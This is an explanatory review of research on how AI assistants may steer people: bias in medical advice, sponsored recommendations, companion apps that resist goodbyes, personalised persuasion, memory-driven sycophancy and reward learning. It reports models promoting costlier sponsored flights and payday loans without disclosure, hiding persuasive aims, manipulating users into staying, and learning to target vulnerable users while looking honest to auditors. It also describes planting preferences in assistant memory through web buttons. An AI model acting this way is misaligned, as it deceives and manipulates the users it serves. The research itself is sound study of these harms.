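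Chan and colleagues also report that personalisation can reinforce bias, meaning that a summary adds or strengthens a biased framing of a protected group. This was rare. The highest rate was 6.5% of summaries, for Qwen3-4B, a very small model, when it worked from life stories. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had no cases. These rates are uncertain because the automatic scorer agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

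### Does medical advice depend on who the patient is?

The most-cited evidence of bias in medical advice is a *Nature Medicine* study of emergency care by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeated each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Although the medical details stayed the same, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

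Other groups got more intervention instead of less. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models in Omar's study more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments several times as often. Unneeded procedures carry risks, and an unneeded psychiatric referral can be insulting. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

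Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in Black patients, and a model trained on medical writing might learn to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 56 cases to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, changing only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested with a name. In the larger of their two studies, they made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same condition and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered more opioids.

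Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when it gets exactly the same question again, which many audits leave out. Changing the patient's identity altered the answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did. The choice of model mattered much more. For the same White men, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. The study could rule out all but very small differences in pain ratings, but it was less precise about opioids, so it could have missed a modest bias in prescribing.

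These results conflict less than they seem to. Young and Matthews tested race and sex, while some of the clearest effects in Omar's study concerned income, housing and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage with a similar pattern. Homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led models to misjudge a patient's priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be especially careful about race. The type of decision probably matters too, and so does the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

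Unlike race, housing and income can be good reasons to change the advice. A doctor might sensibly keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight after a minor operation, or ask whether someone has a fridge before prescribing insulin. But a patient's poverty doesn't justify ordering fewer scans for the same symptoms.

People who ask a chatbot about their health rarely state their demographic group, but they do write in their own way. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold medical cases in patients' voices without stating race or income, and the models became less accurate. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that medical advice varied with features of a user's language that are linked to social groups. If a model interprets clinical prose more accurately than everyday speech, patients who are least able to describe their symptoms in clinical terms will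 get the worst answers, even if the model never infers who they are. In *Dr. Bias* (2025), Kondrup and Imouza did state who was asking, and models gave Indigenous and intersex patients answers that were harder to read.

Nearly all these tests reached the models through the interface for programmers, not the apps that patients use. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 real patients' questions to GPT-5.3 through both that interface and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were about 40% longer, and easier to read, but the diagnoses, tests and referrals they mentioned differed only slightly more than when the researchers repeated a question in the same system. This suggests that findings about medical content apply reasonably well to new users of the app. However, the researchers had switched off memory and connected no medical records, so they did not test what happens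 to users when the assistant already has information about them.

### May a health service use fear, guilt or identity?

The harms so far are side effects, but a service could also deliberately use what it knows about someone's feelings. One persona in the smoking audit, a 68-year-old retired postal worker, mentioned that his grandchildren want him to quit. An assistant could respond with a list of treatments, or it could ask him to picture the children at his funeral and remind him of that image every time he mentioned a cigarette.

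Many people would allow this because the danger is real, he has asked for help, and he named the grandchildren himself. Smokers easily give too little weight to a disease that may be ten years away, and a vivid reminder might only correct that. One honest and proportionate reminder would therefore be acceptable on Noggle's account of manipulation. Some would go further and accept even real manipulation for the sake of several more years of life, much as one might forgive the nurse who flirted with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine.

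The objections hold even though smoking kills. Whoever runs the service decides how much fear is proportionate, and may have their own reasons to want a high success rate. A frightened person may also accept the first treatment on offer without asking about side effects, although medical consent is supposed to rest on a patient's own judgement. Guilt can also make people hide things. A pregnant smoker whose assistant dwells on the harm to her baby might quit, but she might instead keep smoking and stop telling the assistant or her midwife, so neither could help her.

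Appeals to identity in health messages range from harmless to dangerous. Health campaigns often tell people what others do, an approach that *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) describes as widely used. "Most people your age who smoked have quit" is useful information if true. A Muslim user who wants to quit during Ramadan may welcome advice built around the fast, but an assistant that guessed his religion from his name and brought it up unprompted would be stereotyping him. Tailoring advice to identity can also lead an assistant to omit necessary medical advice. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. The allegation is unproven, but the factual floor would be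 a sensible rule for such a case, since a user's faith may affect how an assistant words its advice but not whether it tells them to go to hospital.

Google DeepMind has tested whether emotional tactics change people's minds about health in its experiments on manipulation. These tactics would need large effects for their results to justify them, and the trials of tailored messages give little reason to expect that. Tailoring often adds only a little to plain information, and those trials do not show that fear or guilt would add more. It is also easy for the assistant to get permission. It can ask the retired postal worker whether he wants reminders about his grandchildren, and stop if he later changes his mind.

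## Can digital assistants steer people against their interests?

A commercial assistant can earn money from choices that its users would not otherwise make. Sellers pay commission on each sale, and an app with adverts or subscriptions earns more if people keep talking to it. By contrast, a health service that frightens a smoker into quitting is at least pursuing something the smoker wants. Steering users towards an outcome chosen by someone else does not always hurt them, because a sponsored product may also be the best one. Experiments show that chatbots can steer shoppers very effectively when instructed to, but there is much less evidence about whether companies give such instructions.

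### How adverts reach an assistant's users

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the adverts. Free users can switch them off, but then get fewer messages.

Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes might see a labelled advert for a meal kit below the answer. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the choice of advert depends on the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the advert's own text. If ad personalisation is on, it can also depend on past chats, memories and earlier reactions to adverts. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear in. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* explains that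 these hints guide the matching but do not work like exact keywords. When several adverts qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids both affect which comes first. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a more limited version, which ignores earlier chats at first and asks users before personalising adverts.

Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not users' conversations. OpenAI keeps adverts out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule covers where adverts may appear, but OpenAI does not say on its help page whether a remembered health complaint can influence an advert in a later chat about something else.

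The most important promise is that the adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. If that is true, they work much like adverts printed beside a newspaper article. An assistant could also earn money by changing the answers themselves.

Other companies also sell advertising around their assistants. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by December. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and adverts people see on its apps. Meta's newer agent, Muse, carries no adverts, but an agent that shops for its user could earn a commission without showing adverts.

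### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when sponsors can influence an assistant's answers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a person who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

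Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which offered five books at a time. One version of the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A second experiment, a few weeks later, tested two variants of the persuasive chatbot. One came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other was instructed to hide what it was doing.

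| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

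Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the effect was about the same with all five models.

To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether the chatbot had favoured any books, and which ones. The score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people scored zero because only 22.3% reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, though 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, but it was also less persuasive because it toned down some of its most effective tactics.

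The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. They may still help a little, since Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points. The groups with and without labels also came from separate experiments. Even with labels, people chose sponsored books far more than 20% of the time. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw which books had sponsors but didn't realise that the chatbot was arguing for those books.

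The chatbot rarely lied to promote sponsored books. Its descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average, and it was much more likely to link them to tastes the reader had mentioned. It also added caveats to the other books more often, or described them so flatly that readers had little reason to want them. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the model adapted its tactics to each reader. Still, it suggests the chatbot persuaded people partly by making the alternatives look dull, which readers could hardly notice unless they knew the books.

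### Were those choices against people's interests?

After choosing, participants could exchange their book for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure should have taken the cash more often.

The equal rates suggest that people valued the steered choices no less than the free ones. However, about two-thirds of each group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where prices averaged $7.40, so most participants seem to have cared little about their choice, steered or not.

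The experiment's design also made serious losses unlikely. All five books the chatbot offered matched the request, and the software picked the sponsored one at random, so on average it was as good as the others. Participants also did not pay for it. A real seller would have no reason to choose at random, and might promote whichever book had the highest profit margin or sold worst without promotion. The experiment therefore shows how far a chatbot can move choices but not how much users would lose.

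The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. With the persuading chatbots, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of the others still wanted the book. Those who gave it up may have decided the praise was unfounded or resented the trick.

But people can be content with a purchase without approving of how someone sold it. The persuading chatbot caused process harm whenever it played down a book for reasons unrelated to the reader, though it caused little outcome harm that the experiment could detect. It was also manipulative by Noggle's test, because it directed the reader's attention according to sponsorship instead of the books' merits.

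### A flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict of interest between a company and its customer. Each model played a travel-booking assistant whose owner had sponsorship deals with some airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price.

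Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models, ten open models averaged 47% and two older OpenAI models 53%. They also found that the result depends on which AI model grades the replies. With three different graders, the measured rate for the same 1,000 replies from the open models was 47%, 65% or 71%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but even the lowest of these three is high. Customers who first asked for a neutral comparison table almost never got the sponsored recommendation.

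The models also took account of how rich the customer seemed. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of well-off customers and 48.6% of poorer ones. Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight, which is the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends it divided by the chance that it does not:

log-odds = a − b × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + c × (commission rate × ticket price)

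Here a is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, b is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and c is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $750 is 15% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. If b is positive, the model should recommend the expensive sponsored flight more often to the richer customer.

Maier and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With a 1% commission, it recommended the expensive flight to 93% of customers with $200,000, 71% of those with $5,000, and even 15% of those with $500, who could not have paid for it. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by at most seven percentage points. The customer's budget affected the recommendation far more than the company's commission did. This gives the poorest customers some protection, but rich customers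 gain nothing by paying double for a similar flight.

In another test, many models brought up the sponsored flight even though the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and only wanted to book. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. This figure is especially uncertain, because the three graders used by Maier and colleagues found undisclosed sponsorship in 5% to 34% of the same set of replies, depending on the grader.

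The most worrying test concerned payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. The customer was in serious financial trouble, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote certain lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested promoted them at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. A loan like this could leave the customer much worse off, so the prompt's condition gave the model a reason not to mention it.

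A human sales assistant might also recommend whatever the shop wants to sell. These tests show that most models would readily follow a travel site's instructions to do the same, though they do not show that any site gives its chatbot such instructions.

### Does manipulation make a chatbot more persuasive?

Akbulut and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for emotional manipulation, unlike the researchers in the experiments on books and flights. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or compared two food supplements. Some then had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. Others read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing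 a petition or staking part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues either told a model to use particular manipulative tactics, or gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. They then had another model search the replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

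The second figure is more relevant to ordinary business, because a company might give its assistant a sales target without wanting it to manipulate customers. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

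The effects on people differed between subjects:

- **Finance:** The model was most effective here. Under both kinds of instructions, it changed more people's investment choices than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on their choice.
- **Public policy:** The model changed more views than the cards and got more people to sign petitions, but there was no clear effect on donations.
- **Health:** The results were weak and mixed. The model with manipulative instructions got more people to switch to the other supplement. The model with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Neither clearly changed what people did.

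Gemini's safeguards may have made it less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they appeared to quote other people's reviews. The weak result for health therefore does not prove that people resist manipulation better when their health is at stake.

Using more manipulative cues did not reliably make the model more successful. The manipulative instructions more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but on most measures they changed no more minds than giving the model only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with larger ones. These are correlations, and causation may partly run the other way, since a model might try guilt only after its arguments have failed.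 A company testing its assistant therefore can't judge how much influence it has from the number of cues alone.

The studies did not include a chatbot that argued honestly for the same goal. Part of the advantage over the cards may therefore come from conversation itself, which lets people ask questions, rather than from manipulation. The results also varied by country, with India differing from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of these results depended on a detailed profile of the user, so they do not show whether personal data would make such a chatbot more persuasive.

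### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained an explicit farewell, which gives an app a clear moment to intervene.

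The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, it said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the companions' replies. Those counted as manipulative included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at something the user would miss, claims to need the user, and descriptions of grabbing the user's arm. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it.

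These were real replies from commercial products, but the audit does not show that the companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some users may want a possessive character. On Klenk's account, a company could still be manipulating people carelessly if it never checked why its characters kept them talking. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let people end a conversation.

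To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 Americans talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. On average, participants who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Those who were told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, and those who were told that it existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds. In a follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

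People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint of something more to say made them curious, while the needier replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. This is clearer evidence of steering people against their wishes than the e-book experiments provide, because these users had just said what they wanted. Losing a minute and a half once is trivial, but the time could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

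Dissatisfied users can leave an app, which should discourage manipulation but is a weak deterrent to the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for the reply about grabbing the user's arm. It was 43 for the reply promising one more thing, which had kept people longest.

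### Evidence from services in use

Of the experiments described here, only the companion-app audit tested commercial products as customers use them. In the others, the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions, so the results do not show that ChatGPT or any other large assistant favours advertisers in its answers. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not do this.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that adverts had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. These results are encouraging about the adverts, but they would not reveal steering within the answers. In the e-book experiments, people who used the persuading chatbots rarely noticed any bias and were more satisfied than people who used the search page. The separation OpenAI describes between adverts and answers matters much more than users' impressions, because putting sponsored books first had little effect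 in those experiments, while letting the model argue for them had a large effect.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) argues that assistants create a special risk because people trust a system that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The debriefing results offer some support for this. When people learned about the sponsorship, those who had used a chatbot became less attached to their choice, even if the chatbot had described every book neutrally, while those who had used the search page hardly changed their minds. But trust also gives companies a reason for restraint, because an assistant that people rely on for years may earn more than one they abandon after a scandal. This depends on people being able to find out what the assistant has been doing.

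Outsiders can also steer an assistant's advice without paying its owner. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to plant preferences in assistants' memories. A website might offer a button for summarising the page with AI, but the request it sends also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may recommend the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. The recommendation would carry no label, because nobody bought an advert, and keeping adverts on a separate system would not prevent it. Users might find the entry in their list of saved memories, but they would need a reason to look. The report shows that companies have tried this, but not how often it has changed the advice anyone received.

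## Does knowing more about a person make an AI system better at influencing them?

The chatbots in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues and in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies influenced people without detailed profiles of them. An assistant with years of someone's chats might influence that person more effectively. It could choose arguments that suit them, or learn which of their opinions to agree with. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, it could also learn which users are easiest to win over.

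### Arguments that fit the person

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested single messages. They asked versions of ChatGPT for adverts and political appeals aimed at particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, participants judged the messages and answered questions about their personality, values or politics. If tailoring works, extraverts should like the first advert more than introverts do. The expected pattern was statistically significant in 20 of 33 tests, though never for adverts aimed at agreeable people. The effect was no weaker when participants knew that an AI had tailored the adverts to personalities.

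Most of these tests compared a message that suited the reader with one that suited somebody else, so they cannot show whether the good match helped or the bad match hurt. The last study, with 297 people, also used generic adverts. It asked people how much they would pay, but nobody had to buy anything. People who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The gap was $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both adverts. There was no clear difference for Nike trainers.

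*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether personalised appeals increase charitable donations. Participants read a short appeal for each of six cancer charities, then divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, well-matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, well-matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

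Readers in both experiments found GPT-4.5's well-matched appeals no more persuasive than its generic ones, but its mismatched appeals clearly less persuasive. A wrong guess about someone may therefore reduce an appeal's persuasiveness more than a right guess increases it. This matters because language models often guess users' traits badly from ordinary conversations.

The most striking result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

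When GPT-4 had access to these facts, participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than participants who debated another person. Leaving out ties, this means the personalised model was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

However, that figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without personal facts, GPT-4 had 21.9% higher odds than human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 suggests the facts raised the odds by about 49%. This estimate comes from two groups of 150 people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). In groups that small, only a large difference can reach significance, so the estimate is probably too high. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

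### Facts mattered more than profiles

A much larger set of experiments found that personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models about political issues and gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, a persuasive conversation moved participants just over nine points further towards the model's position than people in a control group.

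The researchers tried several ways of personalising the models. The simplest was to add the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it to the prompt. They also trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party, and trained a separate model that used the same data to pick the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

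The instructions given to the models made more difference. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction, although Matz and colleagues had found that people often preferred political appeals matched to their values. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, so something else about fact-heavy replies could contribute.

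When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because explicitly telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A chatbot that makes 25 plausible claims in nine minutes is therefore at least as worrying as one that knows a person's age and party.

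### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Participants in the advertising studies mostly rated messages, and people can like a message without changing their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings, and found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies of charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

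The value of a profile probably also depends on the format. An advert has one chance to mention something the reader cares about, so it helps to know the reader beforehand. In a conversation, people state their own objections, and a model without a profile can answer them in its next reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from the model tailoring its replies to what people say, which would leave less for a profile to add.

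Another explanation is that some kinds of personal information are more useful than others. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports the view that tailoring works only with richer traits, such as personality or moral values, and not with demographics. But the debate experiment found a large effect using six demographic facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions and found very little gain in persuasion. The difference in sample size seems to me more important. If personalisation really adds about half a point on a 100-point scale, an experiment with 150 people per group could not detect it, and any significant result would be an overestimate.

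The small effect on political opinions may not carry over to shopping. A seller that knows someone hates crowds can tell which hotel to offer and which feature to mention, whereas the arguments for a tax are much the same for everyone.

### Weeks of use instead of one conversation

An assistant also needs an opportunity to persuade. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. Some had an ordinary one, and others had one with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without raising suspicion. The secretly instructed chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave some users of the ordinary chatbot a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which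 moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The secretly instructed chatbot knew which side each person was on, but the subject rarely came up.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of personalisation over five days, during which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version of the chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but equally so with all three versions. At the end, the researchers tested whether people would accept an AI's impossible suggestions for using a household object, and personalisation made no difference to that either.

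People who had used the chatbot with memory did accept slightly more of the plausible suggestions (an effect of 0.17 standard deviations). The amount of personal information they revealed also rose faster from day to day. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they may not hold up. If they do, memory could lead people to reveal more, which would give the system more to remember.

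On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from either personalised version. They may have found it presumptuous. But the version with memory had nothing to remember yet and differed from the plain one only in its instructions to personalise, so those instructions must have changed its advice in a way people liked less.

### When memory makes a model agree

Personal information can also affect someone's decisions by changing how readily the model agrees with them. A sycophantic model, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, can make people surer of the opinions they already hold, though it does not move them towards new ones.

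In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State studied this with real conversations. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which the students sent an average of 90 questions each. They then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

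The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the chats.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
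| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

Knowledge of the student does not seem to have caused the large increases for Gemini and Claude. A full chat history contains everything that the profile summarises, yet it had much less effect on both models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain the difference. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality had no clear effect. Even conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 15 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

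Understanding the person did matter for political explanations. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible US government policy on subjects such as immigration, and students rated how closely each answer matched their views. Chat history alone made no clear difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its answers scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had no understanding of them.

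Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because they could not test commercial memory features through an API. Later tests with artificial conversations point in the same direction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), simulated users voiced a misconception, and the models later had to answer factual questions. Across three memory systems and five models, answers were more sycophantic when the models used a memory system than when they used the plain chat history. Much of the increase arose when the system extracted facts to store. For example, a summary might keep "the user believes X" but drop the surrounding doubts.

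*PersistBench* (2026) reports that models endorsed stored beliefs in more than 90% of its tests on money, identity and work, and that switching memory off reduced the problem substantially. These tests invite the model to agree with a stored belief, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), this kind of sycophancy is hard to notice because the user's belief comes from an old conversation, so nothing in the current question shows why the model is agreeing. If Maria asks in spring whether to drop statistics, her assistant might support the idea because of one remark she made in autumn about stress.

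### What agreement does to people

An AI system's agreement would matter little if people discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version (2025) describes two of these experiments in detail.

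In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One affirmed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was more critical. Afterwards, people who had used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had used the critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the critical one making people more willing to apologise. The researchers measured willingness to apologise but did not check whether anybody did.

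Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They are unlikely to complain about the problem because they experience it as good service. A company that judges its assistant by satisfaction or repeat visits would see an improvement.

### Training on approval

Developers can also train a model directly on users' approval, for example on clicks of a thumbs-up button. Williams and Carroll (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by having language models talk to artificial users and rewarding the answers these users approved of. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everybody else.

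An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that all users approve of 70% of honest answers, but 98 of every 100 approve of 50% of manipulative answers and the other two approve of all of them. A model that is always honest gets 70% approval, and one that manipulates everyone gets 51%. A model that manipulates only the two vulnerable users gets 70.6%, so training would favour targeted manipulation if the model can tell users apart. A profile of each user would make this easier. An auditor who sampled a few conversations would probably see only honest answers.

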